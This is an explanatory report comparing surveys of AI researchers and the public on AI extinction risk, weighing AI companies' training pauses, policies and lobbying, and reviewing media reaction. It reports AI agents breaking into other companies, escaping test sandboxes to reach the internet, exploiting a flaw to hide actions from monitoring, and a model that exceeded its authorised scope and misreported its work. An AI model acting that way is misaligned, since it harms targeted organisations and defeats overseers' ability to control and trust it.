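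AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses in 2024 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The previous survey, presented in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), had a response rate of 15 per cent, and a commenter objected that researchers who don't worry about AI might not have opened it.

If the nine in ten who didn't answer the 2024 invitation were only half as likely as those who replied to give at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent found among respondents. There's no evidence that the difference is this large, and the bias could run the other way if worried researchers are too busy or too tired of surveys to reply. But 28 per cent would still be thousands of researchers, so even a bias this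 large wouldn't make their concern a fringe opinion.

A bigger problem for comparisons with the public is the age of the researchers' answers. The researchers answered AI Impacts' latest survey in December 2024, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but news reports on it appeared in September and October 2026, alongside polls taken after Coxon's resignation. The public poll closest in date to the survey is probably YouGov's from March 2025, when 37 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

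In the more recent Cybernews survey, 30 per cent of respondents thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. Only 8 per cent ruled it out completely, Playtech reported. The survey can't show whether the summer changed anyone's mind, because Cybernews has no earlier results from the same people.

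Asking an AI model doesn't provide a neutral second opinion. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer matched the researchers' 10 per cent. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, with the middle 90 per cent falling between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published surveys and other human writing in the training data, and 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. People who get "about 10 per cent" from a chatbot may well be reading AI Impacts' result without realising it.

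### Extinction

Pollsters usually ask the public whether a disaster is likely, while AI Impacts asks researchers for a percentage. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| Group | Question | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
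| AI experts (Pew) | AI's effect on the US over 20 years | 2025 | 56% positive |
| American adults (Pew) | AI's effect on the US over 20 years | 2025 | 17% positive |
| Machine-learning authors | Chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Machine-learning authors | Same question | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Tournament specialists | Chance of extinction from AI this century | Published 2023 | About 3% |
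| Superforecasters | Chance of extinction from AI this century | Published 2023 | Well under 1% |
| Delphi panel | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 | 21.5% |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | Major risk to humanity from self-improving AI within five years | October 2026 | 64% very or somewhat plausible |
| American adults (YouGov) | AI destroying humanity | October 2025 | 53% very or somewhat likely |

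How the public's 53 per cent compares with the researchers' answers depends on what people mean by "somewhat likely". If they mean a chance of at least one in four, the matching figure is the 26 per cent of researchers who gave at least that chance in December 2024, so the public is about twice as likely to hold this view. If they mean at least one in ten, the matching figure is 51 per cent, and the two groups are about equally likely to hold it. Most people probably mean more than one in ten, which suggests that the public is more worried.

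The gap is smaller in The Argument's mid-2026 poll of registered voters. Only 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause extinction, almost the same as the 26 per cent of researchers. But "likely" without "somewhat" probably means a chance well above one in four, and fewer researchers would put the chance that high. The researchers' question also covered disempowerment, which should have raised their numbers.

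The clearest difference is that a larger share of the public is very pessimistic. In the September 2026 Politico poll, reported by The Express Tribune, 17 per cent of Americans called the risk that AI could destroy humanity almost certain. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, no more than about 5 per cent of researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 70 per cent. Some of the gap could be due to the three years between the surveys, but researchers would have had to become far more pessimistic to close it.

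The public is probably more worried about extinction than machine-learning researchers are, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about general harm. The gap between the public and superforecasters is certainly larger. Safety researchers, however, may well be more worried than the public, since estimates of 20 or 30 per cent are not unusual among them and most Americans who express concern have never given a number.

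There is even less evidence on how the groups compare in their views on losing control. In the same Yahoo News poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become so advanced that people could no longer control it. That is ten points higher than the share who expected AI to destroy humanity, so some people must think we could lose control and survive. Researchers who hold that view would not show up in the answers to AI Impacts' questions about extinction, unless they thought the loss of control would be permanent and severe.

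## What AI companies have done about the risk they describe

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent in a survey gives up nothing by doing so. The heads of frontier AI companies can also act on what they say, because they decide when to train a model, when to release it and which laws to lobby for. An action that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of belief when the sacrifice is large, when no incident forced the company to act, and when outsiders can check that the action happened and how long it lasted.

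### OpenAI's two pauses and its scrapped model

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its AI training. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

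OpenAI didn't say what this cost. The closest it came was in November, when its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Pausing the projects was a real sacrifice, but they may not have accounted for a quarter of the company's staff or revenue.

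Outsiders had no way to check the August pause. The Insider reported in *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* that OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end. OpenAI's head of safety, Mia Glaese, said things were very far from back to normal. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large training run ten days after the announcement.

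Slowing down may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it looked. By 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its computers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At the time, Sam Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. A company that is short of computing power loses less by training less, since it can use the same machines to serve customers. The shortage makes the size of the sacrifice harder to judge, though it doesn't prove that safety was an excuse.

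The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time it had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models. Some succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

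This pause therefore had a specific result, and OpenAI says it came "at a real competitive cost", though it again gives no figure. Outsiders have checked only part of the company's security. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

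OpenAI's decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more revealing, because the company attributed it to the model's behaviour rather than to a break-in. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the release was due in October. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update.

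A model exceeding its instructions is an early form of the problem safety researchers describe. Such a model is also a bad product, since few businesses want an agent that does things they didn't authorise. A company unconcerned about losing control of AI might have made the same decision.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. Filters can stop a customer from misusing the model, but they don't limit how much OpenAI uses it to build a successor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the model as a tool for "your hardest projects".

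### Anthropic's abandoned pledge and its later delays

In early 2026, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has had since September 2023 and which ties more capable models to stronger safeguards. Critics had already noticed an earlier change to the policy. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic originally promised to define its fourth safety level before any of its models reached the third, but released Claude 4 Opus at the third level in May 2025 without having fully done so. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its policy at the time did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

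In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a more important commitment, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company will seldom have the lead the new policy requires. The new policy doesn't require a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when the old pledge would have mattered most.

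The change fits Amodei's view that one company's absence would achieve little. But it left outsiders without a public standard for judging whether Anthropic should have stopped.

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Among leading AI companies, only OpenAI had paused training earlier. The incidents clearly prompted Anthropic's pause, but nobody outside the company could follow it while it was happening.

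The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November are different because no incident prompted the main one, according to Amodei. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

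Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays "costly". It also reported that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines.

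Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he says American companies are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the nearest American rival is three months behind, the delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead over that rival.

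These are upper estimates, because Anthropic hasn't stopped its smaller research projects, and Amodei admits they will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Part of the work would also make sense for a company that didn't fear losing control of AI. The numbers that make up a trained model are among Anthropic's most valuable possessions, and any business would want to protect them from theft.

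The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors is much less of a burden, delaying that work by at most two weeks for each new model. The wait applies only to research into making models more capable, so staff can use the new model for safety work immediately. Reuters saw the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from competition and investors. Amodei says he may lengthen the wait.

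Outsiders can check these steps more easily than the summer's pauses. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop could see whether pretraining had begun early or which model the researchers were using, although the public would learn only what the evaluator was free to publish. METR's first published finding was that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that wants to appear to be slowing down is unlikely to choose to publicize that finding, so its publication is a good sign that the evaluators have some independence.

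On 4 December, the delay, the release pause and the 14-day rule were still in force. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic will keep to them when a competitor releases something better.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down, but Google doesn't appear to have announced a training pause. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google had known since May, it withheld an early warning that could have helped other companies secure their tests before July. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days after OpenAI's admission, but it seems to have searched only after OpenAI had shown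 what to look for.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown but says his company delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A Muse model had broken into another company during a test that Meta disclosed on 5 August, which may have contributed to the delay. Without an outside evaluator, nobody can tell whether Meta held the model back for safety or because it wasn't ready. In August, PYMNTS described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down.

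xAI is the hardest of the five to judge. Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September, but he doesn't appear to have announced any delay at xAI. Of all the company heads, he has the widest gap between what he has said about the danger and any public evidence that his company has given something up because of it.

### Selling shares while slowing down

Anthropic's November listing was the largest share sale on record. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading before settling at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. OpenAI has put off its listing until next year but is raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Bloomberg reported. AI companies raise this much money largely to pay for more computing power, and investors who pay such prices are betting that the companies' products will become much more capable.

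Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit, so a stock market listing doesn't oblige it to race its competitors. But every delay now visibly affects the share price, and many of the people who decide on delays own shares.

So far investors have not penalised Anthropic. Its shares had fallen below their issue price of $83 in the week before Amodei's essay, but on the day he published it they rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45, according to WPXI. That is a gain of about $200 billion for a company worth roughly $1.3 trillion. If investors were rewarding the delay, perhaps because they thought it made a disaster or a ruinous lawsuit less likely, it cost shareholders nothing.

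The share price may have risen for another reason, however. According to Business Standard, Anthropic announced the same day that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm that lowered the company's confidence in two important encryption standards. Investors may have been more impressed by what the next models can do than by the promise to wait for them. A higher share price also wouldn't make up for any customers lost to OpenAI, which claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Anthropic's best Fable model on professional work at a fraction of the cost.

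### Money for and against AI laws

The industry has given political money to both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a network that favours lighter rules, began in August 2025. It is built around a super PAC, an American committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026). Brockman and his wife gave $25 million between them, and Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each. The full list of donors isn't public because the network's non-profit arm can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

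The network says it wants a single national set of rules for AI. Reporters at the news site NOTUS described that phrase as industry code for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

The rival network, Public First, was founded by two former members of Congress and is separate from the London polling firm of the same name. It wants AI companies to disclose more, supports export controls on chips and opposes federal laws that would override state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit in February 2026, on condition that the group didn't spend the money on elections, and Amodei gave another $1 million himself. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in the same month as its gift. The gift was about one four-thousandth of the $81 billion that the company raised from investors nine months later, so it is better evidence of which side the company supports than of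 how much it will sacrifice.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. Leading the Future made him its first target when he ran for Congress. It spent about $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary, and the Public First network spent about $13.2 million to support him. Bores lost in June. With 85 per cent of the ballots counted, he had 35 per cent of the vote and the winner had 39.1 per cent.

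Even so, the result is weak evidence of whether the money worked. A group backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on the winner, and some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run against the AI industry. After the primaries, both networks cut their spending sharply. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it reported $34 million in cash, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. The Intercept analysed official records and attributed the cuts to public hostility towards data centres and AI, according to HR NEWS.

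Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with his essay of 30 November, in which he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. The network he paid for attacked a state safety law's author when there was no federal law to replace the state one, which weakens the possible defence that he wants one strict national standard instead of fifty different ones. The donations came from Brockman, OpenAI's president, and not from the company, which publicly took a different position. OpenAI said in September that it wanted mandatory national safety rules and would continue to support state laws that strengthen AI safety, according to ABC News.

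Anthropic funded a group that opposes overriding state laws, but critics worried that the company's leaked draft of a federal bill would override them. An Anthropic lobbyist has promised to revise that part of the draft.

### What the laws and the White House accord require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, test the models against attack and keep them secure. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may improve its models.

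Amodei cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act as laws that protect smaller companies, because their main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that the threshold spares them the burden, as Lawfare pointed out. Anthropic is well above the threshold, so by supporting such laws it accepts duties that many smaller rivals avoid. The duties are fairly light, though, and Anthropic had voluntarily published a safety framework since 2023. Once a law requires a company to publish its framework and report its incidents, doing so is only weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

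On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them, according to the Associated Press. Amodei says the accord also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

The accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but a court couldn't order it to stop. The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, and xAI and Meta could sign it without giving up any releases.

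Anthropic's record is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. The company pledged to pause, kept the pledge for more than two years, and then withdrew it when competition made it inconvenient, and no one had the power to stop it. Amodei now says only a law can make every company comply. An outside auditor might still be useful, since much of what the companies say about their pauses has had no independent check.

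### Belief, publicity or trouble

Three explanations for this record are plausible. Company leaders may believe in the danger and do what they think competition allows, they may be managing their public image, or they may be reacting to break-ins and the legal trouble that follows. These are the main steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took after the Hugging Face attack.

| Step | Size | Incident behind it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
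|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | Hugging Face attack | Ended |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | None cited | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests | Temporary |
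| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei | Continuing until at least January |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | No end date given | None cited | Continuing |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Up to 14 days per new model | None cited | On trial |

A company that is mainly reacting to trouble will stop after an incident, repair the fault and start again, and OpenAI's two pauses closely match that pattern. Security seems to have mattered more than the courts, since California didn't sue the company until November, although OpenAI's lawyers could have seen a lawsuit coming much earlier. OpenAI also faced political pressure. The Insider reported that a week before the August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg demanding that they stop developing AI. He had no power to make them do it.

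If the companies mainly wanted publicity, they would choose steps that are easy to take and announce but hard to check. The 14-day wait is a small enough sacrifice to fit that motive, and Amodei announced it when Anthropic's shares had been doing badly. The summer pause fits much less well, because Anthropic didn't tell the public about it until the end of August, after weeks in which it could have been taking credit. Moving more than 100 people away from their usual work is also far more than a good headline requires, and a company mainly seeking publicity wouldn't have invited METR to report on how fast the company was accelerating.

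Leaders who sincerely feared losing control but also feared falling behind would slow down a little on their own and press hard for rules that bound their rivals too. Much of Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation, including its funding of Public First and its call for a law. Even its weakened pledge fits, since it lets the company keep going whenever a rival is close. The best evidence against the explanation is the weak draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. OpenAI's request for shared standards also fits, but its president's support for Leading the Future doesn't.

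The explanations can also be true together. A chief executive may have worried about AI for years but acted only when a break-in gave him a reason that his board and investors would accept. The timing of OpenAI's pauses therefore doesn't prove that Altman is insincere, but the pauses are weak evidence of sincerity, because a chief executive who cared only about avoiding another embarrassing attack would probably have ordered them too.

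The best evidence that a company's leaders mean what they say about the risk is a step that no incident forced, that required the company to give something up and that outsiders can check. Anthropic's evidence is the strongest, because its pretraining delay comes closest to meeting all three conditions. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also some evidence, but OpenAI might have made it for commercial reasons, and had a more capable model on sale within two months.

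Even Anthropic's sacrifice is small compared with the danger its chief executive describes. Amodei says a delay of as little as a year could greatly reduce that danger. The six-week delay is about a ninth as long and slows only one company.

The next few months should help show which explanation is right. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic's safeguards aren't good enough by January. An extension would be strong evidence that he believes his warnings if OpenAI or Google had just released a better model and Anthropic's shares were falling. Altman could provide similar evidence by stopping a training run over worrying results, before any agent had escaped. Brockman could show even more simply that he meant what he wrote in November, by publicly asking Leading the Future to stop spending money against candidates who support legal limits on AI.

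## How the warnings are received on social media and in the press

Super PACs that want lighter rules for AI call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). David Sacks, who has started a super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' low opinion of AI. People arguing about the warnings online use the same vocabulary, often instead of responding to the warnings themselves.

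### Where the labels came from

"Doomer" was used before it was applied to AI, and it also describes people who expect peak oil, overpopulation or ecological collapse to bring society down. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology.

The words "doomer" and "decel" come mostly from opponents of the people they describe. Both are popular with supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, who believe that unrestricted technological progress will solve problems such as poverty and climate change. Accelerationists chose their own name, a play on effective altruism, many of whose followers worry about AI. The earliest known trace of e/acc is a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that one of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing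 at Google. By then, Marc Andreessen and other investors had added "e/acc" to their profiles.

These labels encourage people to ask whose side someone is on before asking whether that person is right. In September 2026, Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* found it suspicious that Amodei hadn't condemned Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. That has no bearing on whether Coxon's warning was true. Amodei had told readers in January to avoid "doomerism", but a column Dossier republished in November called him the face of it. If "doomer" covers both Amodei, who sells AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop building it, readers can learn little from the word about what either man believes.

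The label "doomer" can also link an argument to a crime. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The attack may be a good reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

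AI's critics also judge people by their group. In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) found that users of Bluesky, a social network popular with the American left, often treat any use of AI as a moral failing.

### More than two camps

An older pair of stereotypes sorts people who worry about AI into two sides, which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call Ethics and Alignment. In the caricature, the Ethics side cares about bias, inequality and badly treated workers, while the Alignment side cares about extinction. The pause letter of March 2023 made their quarrel much more visible.

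Bristow and colleagues think one disagreement is real and explains many of the others. People on the Alignment side expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while people on the Ethics side think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. But both sides doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same rules. Many people belong to neither side, including security professionals, open-source developers and libertarians.

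Bristow and colleagues worry about ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up until each person belongs wholly to one group. Sorting makes people easier to stereotype and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who can persuade a group because they unexpectedly agree with it. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders are examples, since both have backed campaigns for stronger control of AI.

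The paper is an essay supported by examples, and it includes no survey of how many people fit the stereotypes. Other writers count the camps differently. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by a self-described sceptic, lists four: accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and sceptics. Brooks and Dupuis found five on X.

The number of camps depends on which disagreements the writer uses to sort people. For example, asking whether uncontrollable AI is a serious danger and whether governments should place more restrictions on AI companies produces four camps. Yudkowsky would answer yes to both questions and Andreessen no to both. Timnit Gebru would answer no to the first and yes to the second. Someone who fears runaway AI but fears governments more would answer yes to the first and no to the second.

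Some people consider the worry reasonable but dislike the conversation about it, a view that neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but described the ten days of discussion after Coxon's resignation as absurd and irresponsible.

### What researchers have counted online

Researchers have published few counts of how often people discuss existential risk online. The most useful is *Memes > Doom*, a June 2026 analysis of about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from that year, which had more than two billion views in total. The researchers found the videos through keyword searches, transcribed them and used language models to sort them by attitude and topic, setting the thresholds with samples checked by hand. About three times as many videos embraced AI as resisted it. Most of the videos that embraced AI showed funny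 AI-generated clips or explained how to find a job or work faster.

These were the main subjects of the videos that resisted AI, weighted by views.

| Subject | Share of resisting content |
|---|---|
| Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Job losses | 13% |
| General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

Existential risk accounted for about 2 per cent of the total, if resisting videos were a quarter of all videos and existential risk made up 8 per cent of those. This figure is rough because the three-to-one ratio is based on videos, while the 8 per cent is based on views. Many of the most popular videos on the subject simply showed Geoffrey Hinton or another famous expert giving his opinion.

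The 2 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many people care about existential risk. Data centres got a smaller share, yet five months later American voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit them. One commenter also pointed out that the study measured the attitudes of people who make videos, not those who watch them. A cheerful AI clip can have two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop".

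Brooks and Dupuis studied the AI debate on X by starting with about 50 accounts they considered serious about AI and using data on whom those accounts followed to find others. They collected 400,000 posts from roughly 740 accounts, going back to March 2023, and had an AI model summarise each account's views and group them. The five groups were people who trust institutions and testing to make AI safe, people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, people who want to build it quickly, supporters of open-source AI, and sceptics who doubt that today's methods will lead to it. The sample left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. The results describe how insiders disagree and can't be used to estimate what share of all posts on X concern extinction.

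Brooks and Dupuis also compared Bluesky with Truth Social, the network owned by Donald Trump's media company. They used GPT-5 to extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each. Bluesky users mostly ridiculed AI safety concerns and dismissed AI as hype. Some Truth Social users did too, but others cited Yudkowsky and Soares in good faith.

The headline result was that 64 per cent of claims on Bluesky were very negative about AI, compared with 15 per cent on Truth Social. A reader objected that the accompanying chart showed 64 per cent of Bluesky claims as somewhat negative and 15 per cent as very negative. Dupuis replied that the work was exploratory and not rigorous enough for hard conclusions, though he was much more confident that Bluesky had very little positive content about AI.

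The ridicule on Bluesky is also hard to reconcile with the polls. In September 2026, 61 per cent of American liberals told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, well above the figure for conservatives. Liberals may have changed their minds in the ten months after Brooks and Dupuis published, or the people who post about AI on Bluesky may never have been typical liberals.

Other projects don't show how the warnings are received either. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examines how Reddit users' opinions of chatbots change when new ones come out. It notes that Reddit users are probably more technical than most chatbot users and that AI may have written some of the posts. Researchers at UC Davis have a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025, but have so far described only preliminary findings, mainly that the videos vary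 widely.

### What the news has covered

Press coverage of AI became more critical well before the present alarm. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes an analysis of The New York Times from 1986 to 2016, which found that articles went from mostly optimistic to more critical and concerned with ethics. Another study found that left-leaning newspapers wrote more about fairness and inequality, while centre-right ones wrote more about competition and national leadership. Chinese state-aligned media hardly mentioned risks at all.

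*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted news articles from several countries using a Massachusetts Institute of Technology taxonomy of AI risks. The share of articles on each kind of risk differed between countries by more than chance could explain, except for privacy and security. The taxonomy puts AI that pursues its own goals in the same broad category as AI that doesn't work well, so a high share for that category could mean many stories about runaway systems or many about unreliable chatbots.

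*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) examined the lesson each news story was meant to teach and found that North American stories were more often cautionary than those from elsewhere. This difference was strongly associated with the general negativity of North American news, which may partly explain why readers there see more warnings about AI.

Coverage of existential risk seems to rise and fall with events. In 2025, Wilson, an advocate of work on AI risk, wrote that the subject had mostly dropped out of the major media since the one-sentence statement of 2023. He thought journalists had treated Altman's brief removal from OpenAI as a boardroom drama. This was his impression rather than a count, but it fits the YouGov polls, in which concern about extinction fell between 2023 and early 2025.

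### The replies to Amodei's essays

Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and the second on 30 November. Nobody appears to have counted the replies, so the examples below show the kinds of reply but not how common each was.

The best-known agreement came from his competitors, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, who endorsed the first essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. ABC11 reported that Altman wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising the manifestos of technology executives, also agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he still didn't want the industry to police itself. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the second essay.

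Critics were just as quick to suspect marketing. Three days after the first essay, Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk". After the second, *Same Song, New Ticker* made a more detailed case. It noted that Anthropic had listed a delay of more than a month among the business risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Five weeks later, with its shares on sale, the company presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety. Outsiders never saw the original start date, so they had to take Anthropic's word for the delay.

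*Same Song, New Ticker* concedes two points that weaken the accusation. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. And the rise in Anthropic's share price that day may have had little to do with the essay, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, Alexander (2026) argued against the suspicion that the warnings are a corporate plot. He wrote that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei, for example, says he was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell shares, but he could still have timed a particular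 announcement with investors in mind, even if he believed everything he said.

After the two essays, critics feared regulation for different reasons. In October, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objected that the rules would protect established companies, and that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A fee that large is a fair reason to doubt an evaluator's independence. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worried more about the state. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

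Others complained that Amodei wanted too little. Häggström compared the second essay to slowing a car in fog from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. In September he had said 50, but he decided that was too generous after reading that Anthropic's own wait would be 14 days. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's optimism. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

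The ridicule often included an argument. Le Pogam called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Another user of X congratulated Amodei on his "PR alchemy", claiming that Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and rebranded the delay as moral restraint. Freedom Bunker notes that the October prospectus had already described the delay as a step to protect the model's weights from theft, which counts against part of this claim. But nobody outside the company can rule out that the model was also late for ordinary reasons. Trump responded to the first essay within three days of its publication by calling fear of AI a "hoax".

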